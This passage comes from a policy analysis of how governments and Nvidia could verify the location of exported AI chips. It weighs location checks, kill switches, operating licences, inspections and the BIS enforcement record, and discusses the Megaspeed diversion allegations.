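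Automatic updates are also a command channel, because whoever can update a read-only agent can replace it with one that isn't read-only. Nvidia avoids this by leaving updates to the operator, but fixes are then slower.

A timed location check needs two-way communication, because the landmark has to send a fresh random number. That message can still be harmless if the program that receives it only accepts a number of fixed length, has the GPU sign it, and does nothing else. Such a program would be short enough for an outside expert to check thoroughly.

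### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection is to send less data. A reply to a location check needs only a chip identifier, the random number and a signature, a few hundred bytes in total. At 300 bytes per reply, a server with eight GPUs could answer four checks per GPU each day in less than 10 kilobytes. A firewall could enforce 10 kilobytes as the server's daily limit on outgoing data.

The limit would also make the connection almost useless for stealing a model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. An intruder who controlled 1,000 servers, each limited to 10 kilobytes a day, would need about 270 years to send them out. If the limit were 10 megabytes a day, to leave room for detailed telemetry, the theft would take 100 days. Passwords and encryption keys are so small that even the tighter limit wouldn't protect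 them.

The program that answers location checks doesn't need to read customers' files, so an operator can run it under an account that has no access to them. A relay at the edge of the site could handle all traffic with the landmarks, so that no GPU server connected directly to the internet. If the relay added 0.1 milliseconds to the round trip, it would loosen the strict distance bound by 15 kilometres. That would be acceptable in Johor but not in Gdansk, where the landmark must receive a reply in less than 0.7 milliseconds.

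**Checking updates before and after signing.** A signature shows who released an update but not whether an attacker altered it before it was signed. Outside experts can compile the published source code and compare the result with the program the company distributes. This works only for published code. Nvidia describes the GPU management software that its agent relies on as open source, like the agent itself, but the installation guide also requires a package of that software whose name ends in "proprietary". An audit should cover that package and the central service as well as the agent.

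By default, the agent deletes its data from the server after 24 hours, but this limit does not apply to the copy in Nvidia's cloud. Export-control auditors need a longer history, because a chip's disappearance might go unnoticed for months. They could keep the date and result of each location check for several years and delete utilization, temperature and fault data within days. Someone who stole the records could still learn where the chips had been, but not when a training run had ended months earlier or which servers had been unpatched at the time.

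These protections are realistic for a small location-checking program. They are harder to apply to Fleet Intelligence because operators use it to find faults, which requires detailed readings from across the server. An operator that wants the maintenance features may reasonably accept the extra exposure. If the aim is only to show that chips haven't gone to China, BIS could accept a separate, much smaller program and leave the maintenance service optional.

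## The dispute over backdoors and remote shutdown

Besides accidental flaws, chip buyers fear that someone will use monitoring as an excuse to build in a way to control their chips. A backdoor is a deliberate hidden or privileged way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. In the summer of 2025, Nvidia and the Chinese government both objected to such features, though China suspected that Nvidia's chips already had them.

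### Four powers over a chip

People use "tracking" for proposals that would give a monitor very different powers. The monitor might be able to read a chip's location or its workload data, meaning the code, training data, model weights or customers' questions on the machine. It might also be able to change the chip's software, including its firmware, or to slow down or disable the chip.

Attackers who gained the ability to read chips' locations would learn where the chips are, but the ability to disable chips could let them shut down a cloud company. The ability to change software is the broadest, because anyone who can replace a chip's firmware can probably add the others.

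| Proposal | Read location | Read workload data | Change software | Disable or slow the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act as introduced, May 2025 | Required | Study first, possible requirement later | Not mentioned | Study first, possible requirement later |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | One of several options | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Fleet Intelligence | Yes, apparently as the operator enters it | No, only readings such as utilization | No, operators install updates | No, according to Nvidia |
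| Foster's plan, 2025 | Yes | No | Not specified | Yes, at startup |
| Operating licences | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Not necessarily | Yes, when the licence expires |
| Reduced performance after a failed check | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Yes, by slowing it |

In 2025, before he became co-lead of the Chip Security Act, Representative Bill Foster described a plan that combined location checks with a lock to stop unlicensed chips from starting. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* calls such locks "boot restrictions". The Act left out the lock, but both the Senate version of May 2025 and the House version could have led to something similar after a study.

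### Stopping or slowing a chip

Operating licences would enforce export rules automatically. A regulator or chipmaker signs a licence that names a particular chip and an expiry date. The chip's firmware checks the signature and lets the chip run until that date. If no new licence arrives, the chip stops or runs at reduced speed. Renewal could depend on a location check, so a chip in Shenzhen would not get another licence.

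A chip with a kill switch runs until it receives a command to stop, so a smuggler could defeat the switch by keeping the chip off the internet. Going offline wouldn't defeat an operating licence, because the licence would still expire.

The case for such a lock is that it would hurt the buyer of a smuggled chip, whereas a location check only alerts the authorities to the chip. Suppose a buyer in China would pay $50,000 for an H100 that he expects to use for four years. If each month of use is worth the same to him, a chip that would stop working after six months is worth only $6,250. A smuggler would have to pay much more than that for the chip, so the trade would collapse.

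This assumes that the buyer can't break the lock. He has the chip, and he has more reason to attack a lock that makes the chip useless than a location check he can ignore. He might also reinstall older firmware that doesn't check for a licence, and the H100's protection against this is probably too weak.

Mistakes would also harm honest holders. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, a location check flagged 990 that were where they should be. An inquiry into each flag would take some of the holders' time, but automatic shutdown would disable all 990 chips, several hundred of which could be in one badly connected data centre.

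During a large training run, slowing a chip could do almost as much damage as shutting it down, because the faster GPUs have to wait for the slowest after each batch of data. If one GPU out of 10,000 ran at half speed, it could hold the whole run to about half speed until the operator found and replaced it.

The designs also differ in what an attacker could do with a stolen signing key. With a kill switch, the attacker could stop every connected chip that accepts the command. With operating licences, the attacker could sign new licences for smuggled chips but couldn't shorten the licences honest holders already had. To stop those holders' chips, the attacker would have to block renewals, and holders who tried to renew a week before expiry would have a week to fix the problem. An operating licence is therefore less dangerous than a kill switch if the key is stolen, and a location check is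 safer still because it can't stop a chip.

### Nvidia's statement and the wider objection

Nvidia published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in early August 2025, days after Chinese officials questioned the company about the security of its chips. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). He states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

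Reber argues that a built-in control would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. He accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. He says that Nvidia's monitoring tools work with the customer's knowledge and consent.

He argues mainly against the power to disable chips and doesn't discuss timed location checks. He also mentions CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems that contain Nvidia GPUs. A kill switch in those machines could endanger lives, but the June text of the Chip Security Act covers only products designed or marketed for AI data centres.

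Critics who extend the argument to all monitoring start from the well-supported premise that someone can steal privileged access. In 2004 and 2005, intruders listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, by using wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges for lawful police intercepts. A thief could also steal access to location data, but could do much less with it.

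Critics also point out that people with legitimate access could misuse it. During a trade dispute, the US government might order Nvidia to switch off another country's chips. There is no public evidence that it has tried this, but foreign buyers also have to consider future administrations, which a promise from Nvidia would not bind. Chipmakers already have some power over buyers because they can refuse further sales. This year Nvidia removed half of the Asian companies approved in advance to buy its chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). A kill switch would extend this power to chips customers have already bought.

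The last premise, that a duty to report can later become a duty to accept control, has mixed support. Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary tool, but by November 2026 cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Later that month Nvidia extended the requirement to some neoclouds elsewhere.

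The consent that Reber emphasised means less when a company could lose its chip supply by refusing. But the service still only collects reports. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service cannot disable GPUs or change their behaviour remotely.

The Chip Security Act has moved away from controlling chips remotely. By July 2025 a draft from the U.S. House of Representatives included a clause about kill switches, and the June 2026 text no longer orders a study of changing how smuggled chips work. But under the version published by the House, the Commerce Department would still study "any other method" it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and could later require stronger mechanisms.

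A reporting duty can therefore clearly grow, but there is weaker evidence that it will grow into remote shutdown. A program that only has the GPU sign random numbers can't shut down the GPU. Someone would have to decide to replace that program with one that can, and operators who install their own updates would have a chance to object.

### How far the Clipper comparison holds

Nvidia and other critics compare built-in controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting the authorities listen with legal permission. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. With every call, the chip also sent a block of data identifying its key, so that investigators would know which one to request.

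In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could forge this block. Only a 16-bit check value protected it, so a forger needed about 65,000 attempts on average to produce a block that another Clipper device would accept. The user would keep the strong encryption, but investigators could not find the right key. This flaw, Clipper's best known, let users escape surveillance but did not let strangers listen to their calls, although Reber writes that flaws in Clipper could have let malicious parties tamper with the software.

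The comparison with Clipper fits in some ways. In both cases a government wants a security function in a commercial product for its own purposes, and foreign customers have reason to distrust the result. Blaze's discovery suggests that location checks could be defeated too, since the people with the strongest reason to cheat have the device and plenty of time to study it. The Chip Security Act is more coercive in one respect, because Clipper was officially voluntary.

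The biggest difference is that Clipper needed a central store of secret keys that could decrypt people's calls, while a monitor checking a GPU's signature needs only the matching public key. Someone who stole every public key in a registry still couldn't read any data or imitate any chip. The CAIS Action Fund's fact sheet makes the related point that a location check can't read what a chip is computing.

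The fact sheet defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, and says that location software would be transparent. It also calls Clipper a backdoor, which doesn't fit this definition because the government announced Clipper publicly. The privileged party's powers matter more than whether its access is hidden, and in this respect operating licences and kill switches resemble Clipper more closely than location software does. They also depend on a few central keys that would be very valuable to a thief.

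### What supporters promise and what inspection can show

Supporters are right that a location check needs no access to workloads, but their claims about the bill are less reliable. The CAIS Action Fund says it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) says a clause ensures that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. As noted earlier, the clause is weaker than a ban. The CAIS Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. But the June text would let Commerce keep a record of every covered product's location and user, and require companies to supply the information.

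Another reply is that outsiders can inspect the Fleet Intelligence agent's published code and check whether it accepts commands. This is a real safeguard, but it doesn't cover the GPU's firmware or Nvidia's cloud service.

If a GPU did have a kill switch, it would more likely be in the firmware or the circuits than in the agent. Attestation wouldn't reveal it. A pass means that the firmware matches the version Nvidia expects, so firmware with a backdoor added by Nvidia would also pass. A buyer couldn't find a well-designed backdoor by trial and error either, because the command could include a secret 128-bit number, which has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. An independent laboratory could review the firmware's source code under a confidentiality agreement, but buyers would have to trust the laboratory, and the review wouldn't cover the circuits.

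A buyer can still reduce the risk without seeing the firmware. A GPU behind a firewall that blocks all outside messages can't receive a shutdown command. The firewall would not protect against a shutdown date already built into the chip.

The cloud service is also hard to check, because an operator can see what data the agent sends but not who reads it afterwards. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that customers don't have to share locations with Nvidia or the US government by default, and that a spokesman said regulators who wanted data would contact users directly. However, Jacobs writes that Nvidia can see if its chips appear in regions where they are not allowed. Because Nvidia runs the cloud service, customers' privacy may depend more on the company's access rules than on any technical barrier. An auditor would need to examine those rules and the logs of who viewed the records.

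### China's allegation

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. The US had lifted its export restriction on the chip that month. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, says the regulator cited laws on network security, data security and personal information when it asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit proof.

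The regulator claimed that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light. It mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*. The regulator's statement did not name the experts or include technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control" them, Fortune (2025) reported.

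Even if the technology is mature, the H20 may not contain it. The lawmakers' demands suggest, if anything, that it doesn't, because Congress would have little reason to require a function the chips already had. Chinese commentary was also conditional. One government adviser, Pan Helin, discussed what would follow if the chips "really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

The regulator's concern may have been genuine, since the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for two months and Foster had spoken publicly about preventing chips from starting up. But China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and a security warning about Nvidia supports that goal whether or not it is true. Nvidia could hardly have settled the matter with documents, because no buyer can fully verify that a chip has no backdoor.

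The regulator does not appear to have published a technical finding since. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that it had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. This was a press report, not an official announcement, and it does not show that the regulator had found a backdoor.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

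Industry groups warn that tracking requirements would make American chips less competitive. There is some evidence from China that suspicion alone may not drive buyers away. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, more than a year after the summons, according to Eastland. FDD Action cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

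These sales suggest that many Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips despite their government's warning. They don't show that the companies would accept monitoring, because a smuggled chip would probably never undergo a location check. The sales figures also reflect US limits and pressure from Beijing, so they can't isolate the effect of distrust.

Outside China, operators have enrolled more than 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, many of them presumably before Nvidia made it compulsory for anyone. So at least some companies will accept monitoring that also helps them run their machines, though the most suspicious ones may have stayed out. The new conditions in Southeast Asia will be a better test of whether companies accept monitoring. They had been public for only about a month by early December 2026, and Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol, according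 to Tom's Hardware.

Buyers couldn't avoid the Chip Security Act by switching to AMD, because the bill applies to all chips in the controlled categories. The main alternative would be a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. FDD Action, which is campaigning for the bill, quotes former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap will widen to 17 times by 2027. If those figures are even roughly right, few cloud companies would switch just to avoid a location check.

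A defence ministry might prefer a slower chip that no foreign government can switch off, so remote shutdown would probably reduce sales more than location checks would. The loss could grow as other suppliers improve, so strong sales today don't prove that buyers will stay.

The effect on sales also depends on what would happen without monitoring. The CAIS Action Fund argues that broad export restrictions push countries towards Chinese technology too. That argument may persuade a buyer who would otherwise be refused a licence, but a German company that can already buy chips easily has less to gain from monitoring and more reason to object.

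## Checking chips with little or no network connection

Some AI chips can't respond to a landmark server because their owner keeps them off the internet or they are still in boxes. A monitor can visit these chips, seal or track their packaging, or follow the records of who bought and scrapped them. The chips can also sign reports that someone carries out of the building.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech approach in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could start these inspections immediately, while location checks built into chips probably need better protection against tampering first. But inspections work only if the data centre's owner lets the inspectors in.

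### What an inspector has to see

An inspector needs a list of the serial numbers that should be at the site. The list should come from the seller, because a holder who had sold 100 GPUs could leave them off its own list. The inspector then picks serial numbers from the list and asks to see those chips. Picking servers from the racks instead would not reveal any that are missing.

Reading a serial-number sticker proves little because stickers can be moved between servers, as the hair dryer in the Supermicro case suggests. If the chip supports attestation, the inspector can have it sign a random number. An A100 doesn't support attestation, but the inspector can still start the server and run a short test program, which a non-working replica would fail.

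Attestation also makes it harder to show an inspector the same chips twice. Suppose a company has two data centres in Johor and an inspector visits them a week apart. The company could move 200 servers overnight and change their stickers to cover a gap at the second site, but the GPUs would sign with the same keys as at the first.

### How many chips to check

Checking every chip at a large site could take weeks, but a random sample can reveal a gap much sooner. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, each randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − *f* of being there. The chance that all *n* chips in the sample are there is about (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one gap is about

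1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1 percent of the chips missing, 300 checks give a chance of about 95 percent.

| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the site makes little difference to these numbers, so 300 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. But at the larger site, 1 percent is 1,000 chips, which is a large loss. Noticing 100 missing chips there would take about 3,000 checks.

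The formula treats each check as independent, which is wrong if chips disappear in groups. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs, and smugglers often move whole servers. If 1 percent of the servers were gone, an inspector who picked 38 servers at random and checked all 304 GPUs in them would have only a 32 percent chance of finding one missing. Picking 300 servers and checking one GPU in each would be better.

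Above all, the calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the sample and can reach every chip. If the holder learns the selection days in advance, it has time to prepare substitutes. If the inspector can't enter one room, the holder can claim that the missing chips are there, and the inspector could check 3,000 chips elsewhere without discovering that any are missing. An inspector should therefore count as missing any chip that the holder won't show.

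A gap doesn't prove smuggling, since chips also break. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year mentioned earlier, a site that kept no record of a year's broken chips would have a 74 percent chance of showing at least one gap in a sample of 300. The inspector therefore also needs the site's records of broken chips.

### Records, seals and trackers

Good records let an inspector work out how many chips should be present. A site that received 10,000 GPUs, sold 400 and scrapped 45 should have 9,555. If the inspector counts 9,300, the holder has to explain the other 255. The buyer's records should show the same 400 GPUs arriving. Scrapped chips need more care, because a holder could report a working GPU as scrapped and sell it. To guard against this, the holder could keep dead GPUs until the next visit or destroy them in front of a witness.

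A tamper-evident seal is a tag, wire or fibre loop that breaks or visibly changes when someone opens whatever it seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras to watch nuclear material between inspectors' visits. On a box of GPUs, an intact seal is evidence that nobody has removed the contents since an inspector sealed the box, so the inspector doesn't have to open it again. The seal doesn't show what was in the box when it was sealed, and a smuggler could move the whole box with the seal intact.

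Seals work better for boxed or stored chips than for chips in use. Technicians have to open servers to replace faulty parts, and if a site broke ten seals a week for repairs, a broken seal would soon stop being a useful sign of tampering.

Trackers can locate chips in transit before installation, when a timed check can't work. A tracker finds its position from satellites or mobile masts and reports it over a mobile network. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought were at high risk of diversion.

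A tracker shows only its own location, and a smuggler who finds it can leave it behind. In the Supermicro case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the original packaging would have been left behind. A tracker inside the server is harder to find, but the metal case can block its signal. Batteries also run out, so trackers are most useful for the few weeks between the factory and the data centre.

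### Signed reports carried by hand

An isolated site can still use attestation. The monitor issues a fresh random number. Nvidia's GPU attestation uses a 32-byte number, or 64 hexadecimal characters, which is short enough for an employee to type in from a sheet of paper. The GPU signs a report containing the number, and someone carries the report out on a disc for the monitor to check.

A valid report proves that the GPU, or something else with its key, signed the report after the monitor issued the number. It can't show how far away the GPU was, because a courier might take two days, long enough for the holder to send the number to a GPU in Shenzhen and get back a genuine signature.

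The monitor therefore has to locate the chip in another way. An inspector can watch the GPU sign a message while the server is disconnected from every network. Alternatively, the inspector can connect a small landmark server to the site's internal network. A reply from the GPU within 1 millisecond would place it within 150 kilometres of the landmark, even under the strict bound, and the test needs no internet connection. The inspector's equipment could carry malware, though, so the site might insist on supplying the machine and letting the inspector test it first.

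A site could also send its reports out through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. This would stop outsiders from sending commands in, but it would also stop the monitor from sending in random numbers for the GPU to sign. Someone would still have to bring those numbers in, one at a time. Otherwise, the holder could have the GPU sign a year's supply in one day and then sell the GPU.

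Even a one-way link could carry stolen data out, so the site should limit it to small reports in a fixed format. Discs and USB drives can also carry stolen data out, and they can bring malware in. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, could spread on USB drives and probably reached Iran's isolated uranium-enrichment plant that way. A site can reduce the risk of malware by using a new disc for each report and never bringing a used one back in.

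### Megaspeed's unopened boxes

Inspectors visited Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the unexplained shortfall of chips, more than once but did not establish where its chips were. The company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

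A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. US officials worried that the company could ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. The Arabic article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا* relays this account from unnamed people who spoke to The New York Times.

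Nvidia also sent teams to Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres. Huang told the Senate that the teams reported finding no evidence to support the claims of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. Some of the equipment they saw was also in boxes. Huang said the boxes alone were not suspicious, because computers often wait weeks or months before being installed. But The Korea Times quoted him as saying that at some point "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all ...". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped sales to Megaspeed.

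The Commerce and Justice departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Their joint statement gives no reason for this, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The public explanation comes from Huang, who says he learnt of the decision only afterwards. BIS agents and Singaporean officials also carried out an in-person check at Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive.

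The halt may not have worked. Chris McGuire, the former US official quoted earlier, says Megaspeed kept buying chips, and he has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports his claim and says the joint statement doesn't address it. RedState is a partisan outlet, and McGuire's claim needs confirmation from sales records.

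The claim that Megaspeed sent chips to China remains an allegation. The departments announced no charges against the company in their statement, and Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Megaspeed says it conducts lawful business and complies with US export controls, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. It also says a US law firm will make a full inventory of its GPUs.

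That inventory could answer much of the question if the lawyers open every box and compare the contents with Nvidia's shipping records. Counting boxes would not be enough. A boxed GPU has no power and can't sign anything, so an inspector who found 500 boxed servers would have to open a random sample, start those servers, and seal the other boxes until the next visit. If the company refused access to 50 of the boxes, the inspector couldn't draw any conclusion about those 50, even after opening all the others.

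### How many checks BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 visits to foreign buyers, called end-use checks, in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, not just chips.

Export control officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of these checks, or roughly 1,620. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), which works out to about 135 checks per officer. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas and that the administration wanted 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). His figures may include officials other than export control officers, but the requested increase of 40 matches the number of additional officers given in Sandler, Travis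 & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

Even 65 officers could visit only a small share of buyers. BIS made 174 checks after shipment on exports to China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year, about one for every 10,000 exports, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The share checked could be much higher for AI chips, because the total includes many less sensitive goods. The auditors also looked at 99 checks from 2020 to 2024 that were still open in BIS's system and found that BIS had never carried out 23 of them.

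The sampling formula also assumes random selection, whereas BIS's specialists look for risky shipments. This could work better if they were good at it, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covered controls on Russia and Belarus, found that the specialists used inconsistent methods and that none carried out a risk assessment. One searched shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years.

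BIS also notifies the foreign government, the company or both before a visit, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare. Prosecutors in the investigation that led to Hao Global's guilty plea allege that another defendant helped organise sham inspections to mislead US authorities about where Nvidia chips were going, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

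Many visits are inconclusive. Of the 676 checks in the Russia and Belarus audit, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. An unverified rating means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the officer couldn't find the company or the company restricted access. Specialists are then supposed to add the parties to a watch list for closer screening, but they failed to add 15 of them and added others more than a year late.

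### Remote checks, visits or both

A visit can cost less per chip than a remote check if the site is large. BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year, or about $408,000 per position. If an officer needs five minutes per server, checking 300 servers takes 25 hours. The officer could probably finish a site that size in a week and make 40 such inspections a year, at about $10,000 each. The table's cost for remote checks is the later IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks, divided by 100,000 chips.

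| | Remote timed checks | Site inspections | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $25–$125 per chip a year | $1 per chip per visit with 10,000 chips, $100 with 100 | Landmarks plus selected visits |
| Frequency | Several times a day | Perhaps once a year | Daily checks, with visits when something looks wrong |
| Intrusion | Low, if the chip sends only signed replies | High, because outsiders enter the building | High only at the sites inspectors visit |
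| Exposure to attack | A lasting network connection | No internet connection, but visitors and their equipment could cause harm | The connection, plus occasional visitors |

At that pace, 25 officers could inspect 1,000 sites a year, but they would have no time for any other controlled goods. An inspection also shows only which chips were there that day. If a holder sold its chips a week after an annual inspection, inspectors might not notice for nearly a year. Daily timed checks would raise an alarm much sooner.

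Most commercial clouds would probably do best with both inspections and timed checks. An inspector could confirm on the first visit that the listed chips had arrived and that each had the expected key. Timed checks could then show whether the chips stayed in the area, and BIS could save later visits for chips that were still in boxes, had stopped replying or had repeatedly failed the check.

An air-gapped site needs inspections and hand-carried reports, because a permanent connection would defeat the purpose of isolating it. The Chip Security Act's June text accepts audits, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* presents them as a way to protect such sites. An inspector could check a random sample of chips once or twice a year, with the site's staff present. Signed reports between visits would show that the keys were still in use, but the inspector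 would have to confirm the chips' location at the next visit.

A defence ministry may refuse to admit foreign inspectors, or may not want them to learn how many chips it has. BIS could accept a formal statement from an allied government instead of an inspection, if it trusted that government enough not to need independent evidence. Otherwise it would have to refuse the licence or accept that it might never learn where the chips went.
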